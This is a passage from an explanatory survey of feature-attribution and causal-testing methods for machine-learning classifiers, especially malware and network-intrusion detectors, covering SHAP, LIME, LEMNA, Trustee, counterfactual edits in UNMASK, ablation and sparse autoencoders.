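M is the number of features, S runs over all sets that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Suppose a detector gives these malware probabilities for an unsigned file with high entropy:

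| Known features | Output |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| No certificate | 0.30 |
| High entropy | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The missing certificate adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.40. High entropy adds 0.10 or 0.50, for a score of 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Most of that rise occurs only when both features are present, and the Shapley value splits this joint part equally between them.

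Lundberg and Lee prove that, among scores that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The scores must account for the model's full output, a missing feature must score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's score must not fall. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, which is infeasible for data like EMBER2024, so software usually uses sampling or shortcuts for particular types of model.

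The formula also doesn't define how to treat a feature as unknown, and most models need a value for every input. Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown values from files that share the known ones, as in the observational average described earlier, while interventional SHAP fills them in from files drawn at random. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, then offer feature independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the calculation. The two versions would agree if the features were independent.

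### Why SHAP is unreliable alone for malware

Mohseni and colleagues argue that SHAP explains a game the analyst defines by choosing the players, the background files and the rule for missing features. The arithmetic can be correct for that game and still describe the detector or malware poorly. Interventional SHAP queries the model on the unrealistic mixtures of files described earlier. Conditional SHAP avoids these mixtures but can assign importance to features that the model ignores.

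For example, suppose a detector uses only entropy, outputting 1 if a file's entropy is high and 0 otherwise. Half of all files have high entropy, but 90% of files from an old compiler do. We want to explain the detector's output for a high-entropy file from the old compiler.

| Known features | Conditional output | Interventional output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old compiler | 0.9 | 0.5 |
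| High entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, the compiler scores ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2, and entropy gets the remaining 0.3. In the interventional version, the compiler scores 0 and entropy 0.5, which correctly describes this detector. Suppose that in another collection only 10% of files from the old compiler have high entropy, while the overall rate is still half. The compiler's conditional score becomes ½(0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2. The detector and the file are the same, but the compiler now appears to be evidence that the file is harmless. Mohseni and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, but they do not demonstrate one on a real detector.

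They also prove that if m features all encode the same fact and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/m of the credit. Because packing leaves several traces in a file, a detector's dependence on packing could be split across several modest scores, each ranked below an unrelated feature that matters less. Adding up the scores of related features would help, but the analyst first has to know which features are related.

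To test this, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of 20 features to a tree-based detector for the EMBER-2018 dataset. The original features' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5% compared with the predicted 50%, while accuracy did not change. When they varied the number of copies up to 100, the mean loss was about 45%. The results were erratic with a second type of tree model, where some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution and others briefly gained some.

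This experiment supports the proof less than the close match suggests. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how many copies the trees use at their decision points, which only training can determine. If they retrained the detectors with the copies included, some copies became real inputs to the new models, and SHAP correctly credited them. The experiment does show that SHAP rankings can differ greatly between two equally accurate detectors given the same information.

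Evidence from another security task also counts against using SHAP alone. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which uses logic to derive explanations. SHAP's explanations varied more between examples of the same attack and sometimes missed features central to how the attack worked. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a limited diagnostic that should be used with a stated data distribution and checked by someone who knows the domain. That seems right, though SHAP can still suggest which features to test.

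### Local surrogates: LIME and LEMNA

Another way to explain a prediction is to fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, usually by removing random groups of features, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses its coefficients as the attributions. Lundberg and Lee show that this procedure produces Shapley values under a particular choice of weights. LIME's own weights are heuristic, so its scores need not add up to the model's output.

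A linear model is a poor fit if the detector's behaviour changes sharply near the input. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018), designed for security applications, instead fits a mixture of several linear models and takes its explanation from the one that best fits the area around the input. It can also limit how much the coefficients of neighbouring features differ, so a run of related bytes gets similar scores.

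Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a classifier for malicious PDF files, using 500 altered copies per explanation. LEMNA's typical error in reproducing the classifier's output was 0.0264, compared with 0.1178 for LIME. They also transplanted each file's top five features into a file of the opposite class, which changed the predicted label in about 75% of cases. LIME did no better than choosing features at random. They set the limit on neighbouring coefficients very loosely for this classifier because its features are fairly independent, so LEMNA's advantage probably came from its mixture of models.

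Later evidence is less favourable to LEMNA. *SoK* (2022), a separate study of explanation methods in security analytics, cites findings that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP in security applications. Nadeem and colleagues applied all three to one network connection and got three different top features. SHAP ranked the connection's state first, LIME ranked its source port first, and LEMNA gave almost all the weight to a field that marks the type of service. They had not tuned LEMNA for tabular data, so its result may reflect the settings more than the method. But an analyst who ran only one tool would not have known that the others ranked different features first.

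### Trustee: a surrogate tree for the whole model

Explanations of single predictions can mislead if the analyst picks unusual examples. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov et al., 2022) introduces Trustee, which instead builds one decision tree for the whole model. Trustee needs only a dataset, usually the training data, and the ability to query the model. The numbers below are the paper's suggested starting values.

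1. Replace the labels in the dataset with the model's own predictions, because the tree should copy the model's mistakes as well.
2. Draw 30% of the data at random, fit a decision tree to part of the sample and test it on the rest.
3. Add the test examples on which the tree and the model disagree back into the dataset, with the model's answers, so that later trees are more likely to learn them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity, meaning that its predictions best match the model's.
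5. Prune this tree to the ten branches that handle the most examples.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and choose the pruned tree that agrees most often, on average, with the other nine.

Pruning makes the tree readable. In one case, the unpruned tree had 899 nodes. The last step guards against an unlucky sample. In 50 runs without it, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

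Trustee then produces a trust report, which shows the tree, the proportion of examples on each branch and the range of values that the main features take. The report can also show what happens when developers remove the top features and retrain the model. If accuracy barely falls, Jacobs and colleagues treat that as a strong sign of spurious correlations. But redundant features that do belong to the task would produce the same result, so an expert still has to look at what the model uses instead. Jacobs and colleagues developed Trustee for network traffic, and *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) applies it to packed malware.

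One case is nPrintML, an intrusion detector whose features are the 4,480 individual header bits of a connection's first packets. On a public dataset of staged attacks, it had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Trustee's tree matched it with a fidelity of 0.999, and the tree's top branches split on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. In the staged data, the attacks came from machines outside the network and the benign traffic from machines inside it. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that started the counter at 64, and one type came from a Windows machine that started it at 128. The model could therefore use the counter to identify the attackers' machines without any information about what they were doing.

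Jacobs and colleagues blanked out these bits and other prominent features, retrained the detector and repeated the process until only one header field remained, yet the F1 score was still 0.990. They then tested the original detector on traffic from their university, where its average F1 score fell to 0.282 and it detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service connections. The university's traffic differed from the staged data in many ways, and its labels came from another detection system, so the time-to-live field may not explain the whole drop. Still, the detector had clearly learned much about the staged dataset that didn't help elsewhere.

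A tree can match a model perfectly and still identify the wrong causes, as a second case shows. A neural network separated VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee's tree tested only three of those bytes and reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. Most VPN samples lacked a header that the other samples had, so the same byte position held a protocol number in one class and part of a hardware address in the other.

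Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. If the tree had described how the network worked, the network should have misclassified every VPN sample, but its average F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network may have used the three bytes as one of several redundant clues, or it may never have used them. Measuring the tree's fidelity on ordinary data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the clues always occur together there.

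The third case concerns Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. A classifier detected every Heartbleed example in the test data, which contained as few as three. The top rule in Trustee's tree flagged any connection with a very large packet from the server. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the timing of the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well, because the original attackers had never closed their connections. The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection, and the classifier missed all of them. The server's packets in these attacks were about as large as before, so the tree's top rule would presumably have flagged them. The tree correctly indicated that the classifier had learned something narrow, but its top rule did not accurately describe what the classifier had learned.

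### What attributions imply about cause

With integrated gradients, a feature that the model ignores always scores zero. A score clearly different from zero therefore means that the output depends on the feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. Interventional SHAP supports a similar inference, but conditional SHAP does not, as the compiler example showed. Even when the inference holds, the model may depend on the feature only for artificial inputs that no program could produce, and changing the feature in the actual file may not change the verdict.

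A zero attribution is weaker evidence, because integrated gradients can assign zero to a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0), evaluated at (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients assigns it the full credit of 1 and assigns the second input 0. Shapley values assign each input 1/2, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. For an analyst looking for causes, though, the zero is misleading. Setting the second input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so a shortlist based on integrated gradients would omit a but-for cause of the output.

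A score's size is also only a rough guide to the size of the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a neural network with the effects of changing those features directly. Larger scores tended to go with larger effects, but the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28 for the two types of classifier tested. The scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. Internal features may behave differently from the contents of a file, but the result is a reason not to assume that the highest-scoring features have the largest effects.

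There is also no single agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An evaluator can remove the top features and measure how much the output changes, keep only those features and check whether the output stays about the same, or check how well the scores predict the effect of other changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

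*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, two of the properties that make integrated gradients and SHAP attractive. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores. In the worst case, methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The proof covers model classes as flexible as neural networks, and tasks that include identifying spurious features. This doesn't mean that attributions are usually worthless, and the time-to-live field shows that a shortlist can lead to a real problem in the data. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once an analyst has a precise question, running the model repeatedly on chosen inputs can answer it better than many complex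 attribution methods.

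## Testing candidates by changing the input

A high attribution score or a prominent rule in a surrogate tree only makes a feature a candidate. To confirm that the feature causes a prediction, an experimenter changes it in a real input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. It is hard to make an edit that isolates the feature's effect. If the edit also changes the correct answer, a good model should change its output too. If the edited input is unlike anything in the training data, the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the feature changed.

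Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava describe a full protocol in *UNMASK*, from finding candidates to retraining the model. They worked with text, which is easier to edit than a compiled program. Their main task was natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a large set of such pairs. They chose these models because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses, so they could check their results against that research.

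### Finding patterns worth testing

In the protocol's first step, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false. One line returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" or "didn't". The same line can later count the pattern in the data, check that an edit has removed it and sort examples into groups for retraining.

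A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava discarded duplicates and broken code, which left 172.

The next step is to find which patterns correlate with a label. The table shows how many of 3,000 examples, 1,000 for each label, contain the negation pattern. The counts are calculated from the rates Ravuru and Srivastava published.

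| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 278 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,722 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a negation word in the two columns:

(316 / 684) ÷ (278 / 1,722) ≈ 2.86

A value of 1 would mean no association. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated.

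With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 such tests. If no pattern had any real association, about 26 tests would still fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The protocol therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. This limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the accepted pairs to 5%. In practice, a pair needed a probability of about 0.004 or less.

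Each surviving pattern must then pass again on the 30% of examples held out from the first round, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Patterns that looked strong by chance will usually fail this second test. Ravuru and Srivastava also dropped patterns that predict the label too weakly, and those that occur in more than 90% of a label's examples, since these very common patterns may be part of what the label means. They grouped patterns that tend to occur together, kept one from each group and took the ten with the highest scores.

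### Why an odds ratio does not prove reliance

The introduction to *UNMASK* gives 2.86 as the odds ratio for the word "never", but the paper's tables give that value for the whole list of 21 words. In either case, the calculation uses only sentences and labels, so the odds ratio is the same for every model trained on MNLI, including one that ignores negation.

A correlation between "never" and the model's contradiction predictions also would not show that the model relies on the word. Contradictions in MNLI contain "never" more often than other examples do, so even a model that understood both sentences perfectly would show the same correlation.

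Correlations can also mislead in research on models that write code. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* that bugs in the input correlated strongly with how well the models predicted code, but appeared to have no causal effect on performance. Other properties of the code, such as its length, can affect both the presence of bugs and the models' performance.

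### Screening on counterexamples

Before collecting edited examples, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples where the pattern points to the wrong answer, such as a hypothesis that contains "never" but follows from the premise. A model that relies on negation should wrongly predict contradiction for these examples unusually often. They compared how often the model did this with how often it predicted contradiction when the pattern was absent, and kept the pattern if the difference was significant at the 1% level.

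All ten patterns passed the screen on both models. The screen could not show that any of them caused errors, because it compared different sentences. Sentences with "never" may differ from the rest in length, topic or difficulty, any of which could raise the error rate.

### Making and checking the edits

A counterfactual edit removes this problem by comparing each text with a version of itself. The protocol makes one as follows:

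1. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern, changing as little as possible and preserving the relationship between the two sentences.
2. The pattern's Python code runs on the new version to confirm that the pattern has gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended label, and a program checks that the two agree.
4. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback, for a limited number of rounds.

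In one published example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis is that neither kind may, because no one knows this style of construction. The edited hypothesis, which still contradicts the premise, is that they cannot use the form because the style is unknown.

The example's list of 21 negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the code reports that the negation is gone when the sentence still contains one. A model that responds to negation in general might barely change its output, and the test would underestimate how much the model relies on negation.

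A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from a dataset of online comments. The correct label stayed the same in 45 of the MNLI edits and 49 of the comment edits. Edits that change the correct label can make a feature look causal when it isn't. For example, if an edit softens "never" to "rarely", the pair may stop being a contradiction, and a good model should then assign less probability to that label. If this happened in a tenth of the edits and lowered the probability by 50 percentage points each time, the average would fall by 5 points even if the model ignored the pattern. The RoBERTa results make an error that large less likely, because the same edits moved RoBERTa's average by less than 3 points for three of the patterns.

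### The paired test and its results

For each original text and its edited version, Ravuru and Srivastava calculated the change in the probability of the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

They then used a paired t-test, which divides the average change by its standard error:

t = mean(Δp) / (s / √n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the changes and *n* is the number of pairs. A pattern counted as causal if removing it lowered the probability by more than 3 points on average and the result was significant at the 1% level.

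This test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The confirmed patterns were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table lists six of the ten patterns, with the average shift for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift (points) | Pairs | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
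| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

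The odds ratio was a poor predictor of which patterns the models relied on. The negation pattern had the lowest odds ratio of the ten and passed the test on both models, while the pattern with the highest failed on both. The odds ratios also cannot explain the differences between BERT and RoBERTa, since both models were trained on the same data.

The last pattern may have failed only because the test was too small to detect its effect. Its average shift on BERT was about as large as the shift for negation words, and slightly larger when measured against the spread of individual changes in one training run (0.32 standard deviations compared with 0.28). But the pattern is rare and hard to remove without changing the label, so the test had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate a statistical power of 0.34, so the test would miss a real effect of this size about two times in three. They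 still think the model probably does not use the pattern, but the data are equally consistent with modest reliance on it.

They also tried the protocol on sentiment, where a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. It found lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent" with average odds ratios of about 5. None of the testable patterns passed the causal test. The average shift was 0.26 points for the five patterns in one dataset and 0.67 points for the eight in the other.

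Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since the task is about praise. However, BERT may still have used words like "superb" along with many equivalents. Each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so the edited review still contained other signs of praise, and reviews in the second dataset average 231 words. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the information associated with these word lists from inside the network, accuracy on that dataset fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. The edits do show that the prediction rarely depends on one of these word lists when the rest of the review conveys the same opinion.

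### Retraining with the confirmed patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain the models, mostly with methods that change how much different groups of examples count. They evaluated the language inference models on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words. A model that treats shared words as proof of entailment gets about half of these pairs right.

BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%, and RoBERTa's from 74.48% to 78.56%. The best method gave less weight to examples whose labels were predictable from the patterns alone. BERT's HANS accuracy varied by more than 4 points between training runs. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points.

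The second test used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Models trained on it often do badly on comments that mention certain religious, racial or other groups. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into 16 combinations of label and group, and measured accuracy on the combination where the model did worst. Retraining only the final layer raised this accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% for BERT and from 55.66% to 72.12% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with BERT using group labels written by people, whereas this protocol found its groups automatically.

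The causal test itself contributed little to these gains. BERT scored 71.84% with the nine patterns that passed the strictest version of the test and 70.67% with all ten, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. Dropping the tenth pattern did not consistently improve RoBERTa's score.

A model that shifts less under the edits is also not necessarily more robust. On MNLI, retraining BERT's final layer reduced the average shift by 62%, but the retrained model lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy and was no more robust. The edits measure dependence on particular patterns, and a model can depend less on those patterns and still fail when word overlap is misleading.

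### Removing a feature with and without retraining

A classifier's accuracy after a feature is removed can mean two different things, as a 2022 experiment by Arp, Quiring and colleagues shows. They examined two systems that predict who wrote a piece of source code from its style. They used 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants who had all solved the same eight problems in a 2017 programming competition.

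Contestants were in a hurry, so many pasted a personal template into every file, including functions that the solution never used. These leftovers identify the author almost like a signature, but they reveal little about how that person would write other software. Arp, Quiring and colleagues built a tool to delete unused code and measured accuracy in three conditions:

| Training files | Test files | Fall in accuracy |
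|---|---|---:|
| Original | Original | Baseline |
| Original | Unused code removed | 48% for both systems |
| Unused code removed | Unused code removed | 6% and 7% |

The 48% measures how badly the original classifiers do without the templates, and so how much they relied on the templates. The 6% and 7% come from new classifiers trained without the templates, and measure how much information about the author was only in the unused code.

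A model may therefore perform almost as well after being retrained without a feature, even if it relied heavily on that feature before. For example, suppose two features are always identical and a classifier uses only one. Deleting that feature from the test files would ruin the classifier, but a retrained one could use the other feature and perform just as well. A developer who ran only the retraining experiment might wrongly conclude that the original classifier didn't rely on the deleted feature.

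The 48% figure also has a weakness, because the original classifiers were trained on files full of templates and the cleaned files may have differed from them in ways unrelated to the missing information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes this point about images and uses retraining to remove the mismatch. But a retrained model can also learn to use other clues. In one experiment, a model retrained on images with a random 90% of their input features replaced still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images.

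*Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) describes a compromise between the two approaches. Each of the *n* features used by a network traffic classifier had a 1/*n* chance of being absent from any training example, so the model learned to cope with about one missing feature at a time. Features looked far less important with this method than when noise was added to the inputs of an ordinarily trained model. Only the source and destination ports were found to hold much information that no other feature supplied. The drawback is that the experimenter studies a specially trained model, which may not rely on the same features as the one in use.

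### Blanking out sections of a program

The crudest intervention for malware is to overwrite part of the file. De Jonge, at Delft University of Technology, tested this in the bachelor's thesis *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (21 June 2026). The dataset was a private set of 10,010 samples, evenly divided into 14 classes. Twelve classes were kinds of malware, such as ransomware and spyware, and two were harmless Windows and Linux programs. The malware had been disabled but kept its recognisable byte patterns.

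De Jonge turned each file into a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and trained an image-recognition network called ResNet-18. The network assigned 99.93% of the test files to the right class. De Jonge then used three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM) to rank the sections of each class by importance. Grad-CAM makes a heat map from gradients in one of the network's last layers.

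De Jonge checked the rankings by setting the pixels of the top sections to black and measuring accuracy again. Blanking the section that SHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy to 62.92%. With Grad-CAM's ranking, accuracy fell to 76.96% after one section and 38.55% after two. After three sections, accuracy was below 50% for every method, and it always fell more steeply than when de Jonge blanked sections at random.

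For Windows programs, all three methods put .eh_frame among the top three sections. It holds error-handling information that the compiler generates automatically, so de Jonge suspects the network partly recognises the tools used to build each file. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of .eh_frame, because de Jonge blanked the top sections for each class together and reports no result for .eh_frame alone.

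Blanking sections that should not have mattered also lowered accuracy sharply. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% when de Jonge blanked the two lowest-ranked sections, but fell to 64.3% with Grad-CAM's three lowest. Blanking three sections at random lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and blanking Grad-CAM's three lowest left it about 8 points lower still. Grad-CAM may have ranked some sections wrongly, the three sections may have contained redundant clues, or the network may handle pictures with large black areas badly. De Jonge found only a weak correlation between a section's size and its attribution, but did not match the blanked areas for size, so these explanations remain open.

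### Why blanked files are hard to interpret

A program with its code section set to zero would normally crash, and its header would still describe the missing code. No compiler produces such a file, so training would not have taught the detector to respond to it sensibly. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs partly reflects its random starting weights and other built-in tendencies. Two detectors that agree on every real program could therefore disagree about one whose code has been set to zero.

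Using a different filler may help. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of replacing removed features and found that some produced more unfamiliar inputs than others. De Jonge repeated the experiment with random noise instead of black and got similar results, so the damage does not depend on the colour. But a section of noise in an otherwise intact program is also unusual.

Filling the gap with contents from other real files is better, but it creates the unrealistic mixtures described earlier. Let x be the part of the file that stays, z the contents that fill the gap and f the model's output. Mohseni and colleagues show that the average output over realistic files differs from the average over these mixtures by

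∫ f(x, z) [p(z | x) − p(z)] dz

The bracket compares how common the contents z are in files that share x with how common they are in all files. It is zero everywhere only if the rest of the file gives no information about the missing part, which is rarely true of programs.

### Edits that preserve function

An experimenter can avoid impossible files by editing a working program without changing its behavior. The label also stays correct, because whether a program is malicious depends on what it does. For example, the program runs as before when the slack bytes between sections are overwritten, so if the detector's score changes, the slack bytes affected it. The earlier integrated gradients experiment gave slack bytes large attributions, and this test is needed to check them.

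Other features are harder to change. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes the gap between changing a program and changing the list of numbers that represents it. The list is easy to edit, but there may be no way to turn the new list back into a program. The experimenter has to edit the program, check that it still works and measure all its features again. One edit usually changes several features. Adding an unused import, for instance, can also alter the file's size and byte frequencies. The result is therefore the effect of the edit, not of a single feature.

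The causal question determines which side effects are acceptable. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, distinguishes confounders, which influence the feature being changed, from mediators, which the feature influences. To measure a feature's total effect, an editor should hold the confounders fixed and let the mediators vary. For packing, the underlying program is a confounder because its author may pack it to hide what it does, so the experimenter should compare packed and unpacked versions of the same program. High entropy is a mediator, so restoring its original value would remove part of the effect.

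Research on detecting vulnerable source code has more such edits to choose from. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) uses 11, including common ones such as renaming variables, inserting statements that never run and reordering unrelated lines. Edited code can work and still look unlike anything a programmer would write, so the researchers used a standard measure of how predictable text is to check that their edits did not make the code look less natural.

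*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested models on code edited in four ways that left every vulnerability in place, such as reversing comparisons and converting one kind of loop into another. Most of the models became worse at finding vulnerabilities, by varying amounts, which shows that they depended on how the code was written. One model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average.

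Such conclusions are reliable only if the edits preserve the program's behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked by hand 39 published edits that were supposed to preserve what code does, and found that 23 changed it. An edit that accidentally repairs a vulnerability should change a good detector's output, and an experimenter who trusted the edit would mistake this for a spurious dependence. Edits to malware need at least as much care. Running the original and edited versions in a virtual machine can reveal a difference in behaviour but cannot prove there is none, especially if the program hides its behaviour when it detects the machine.

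Edits of this kind also cannot test every feature. For example, removing the file-encrypting code from ransomware changes what the ransomware does. An experimenter can still remove the code to see whether the score falls, but the correct label may change too, so a fall would be a good sign.

### Changing redundant features together

Even a perfect edit can miss a cause if it changes only one of several redundant features, as the three-feature detector showed earlier. The remedy is to make four versions of each file: the original, one with feature A changed, one with feature B changed and one with both changed. Suppose a detector gives a packed program these invented malware probabilities:

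| Version | Probability | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.98 | |
| Ordinary section names | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| More readable strings | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Both | 0.40 | −0.58 |

If the two effects simply added up, changing both features would lower the probability by 0.05. The rest is the interaction:

Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B) = −0.58 + 0.02 + 0.03 = −0.53

Someone who tested the features separately would probably have dismissed both.

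*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a real case in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the researchers disabled two particular units together, the network misclassified more than half of the images of one digit that it had still recognised with either unit disabled alone.

How often redundancy hides a cause from single changes is uncertain. Mueller notes that when several causes contribute to the same effect in a neural network, their contributions often add up, so each can still be detected on its own. When Mueller wrote in 2024, no one had demonstrated complete redundancy, where single changes have no effect, in large language models. The risk of missing a cause is greater when a detector reports only a verdict or a probability already close to 1.

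Testing every combination is impossible with thousands of features, so experimenters need shortcuts such as greedy search, which changes the feature with the largest effect, leaves it changed and then tests the others again. This works well when one feature masks another, because the second begins to affect the output once the first has been changed. It works less well when no single change has a visible effect, because there is then no basis for choosing the first feature.

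Mueller recommends adding a feature where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Doing both can reveal a feature that is redundant in one file but decisive in another. Aghakhani and colleagues ran this kind of test by packing harmless Windows programs.

Knowledge of how files are made can also suggest which features to group. Unpacking a program changes its entropy, strings and section names in one step, and the program still runs. But unpacking also exposes hidden code, which may legitimately raise the score while the loss of spurious signs of packing lowers it.

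Joint edits do not show which pattern mattered. In *UNMASK*, the editor removes all the known patterns in a text together, and the Nepal edit removed four at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each shift as an upper limit on the effect of one pattern, which is reasonable as long as the patterns push the prediction in the same direction.

On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed under joint removal. Edits that removed one of them, interjections, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 24.3 points in one training run. When the editor had to remove only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068). Much of the original shift may have come from the other patterns, or the interjections may matter only in combination with them. To tell which, an experimenter would also have to remove the other patterns while keeping the interjections.

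## Testing features inside the network

A single input feature can be too small a unit to test. MalConv takes about a million bytes as input, and changing one of them will rarely affect its output. Its classification may depend on a pattern spread over thousands of bytes, such as one produced by a particular compiler. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale. A biography can reveal its subject's gender through "she", a first name or the word "husband", and removing one of these clues leaves the others.

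If the network combines the clues into one internal feature, an experimenter can remove their joint effect by switching that feature off. The experimenter also doesn't need to build a working program for every test. But someone first has to find the feature and work out what it represents.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a neuron. Individual neurons rarely have one clear meaning. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) summarises a common explanation, that networks store more features than they have neurons. Each feature is a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and the directions overlap slightly.

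A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that developers train to recover these directions. It rewrites a layer's list of numbers, x, as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

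size of ε + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activations, so most features are zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between them. Training requires many examples of the network's internal numbers, but no labels.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia, they trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons. To interpret a feature, a person reads the passages that activate it most strongly and checks which words become more or less likely when the feature is switched off. In the 2024 version of the paper, human raters scored the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The features that most affected a biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most influential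 neurons.

### Switching a feature off

To switch off feature *i*, the experimenter subtracts its contribution, fᵢvᵢ, from x and runs the remaining layers on the result. Everything else stays the same, including the error ε. The effect is

m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x)

where m is any number calculated from the model's output. This is the intervention defined earlier, applied to a variable inside the network. For example, if a classifier's probability for "nurse" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when a feature for female pronouns is switched off, the effect is −0.35.

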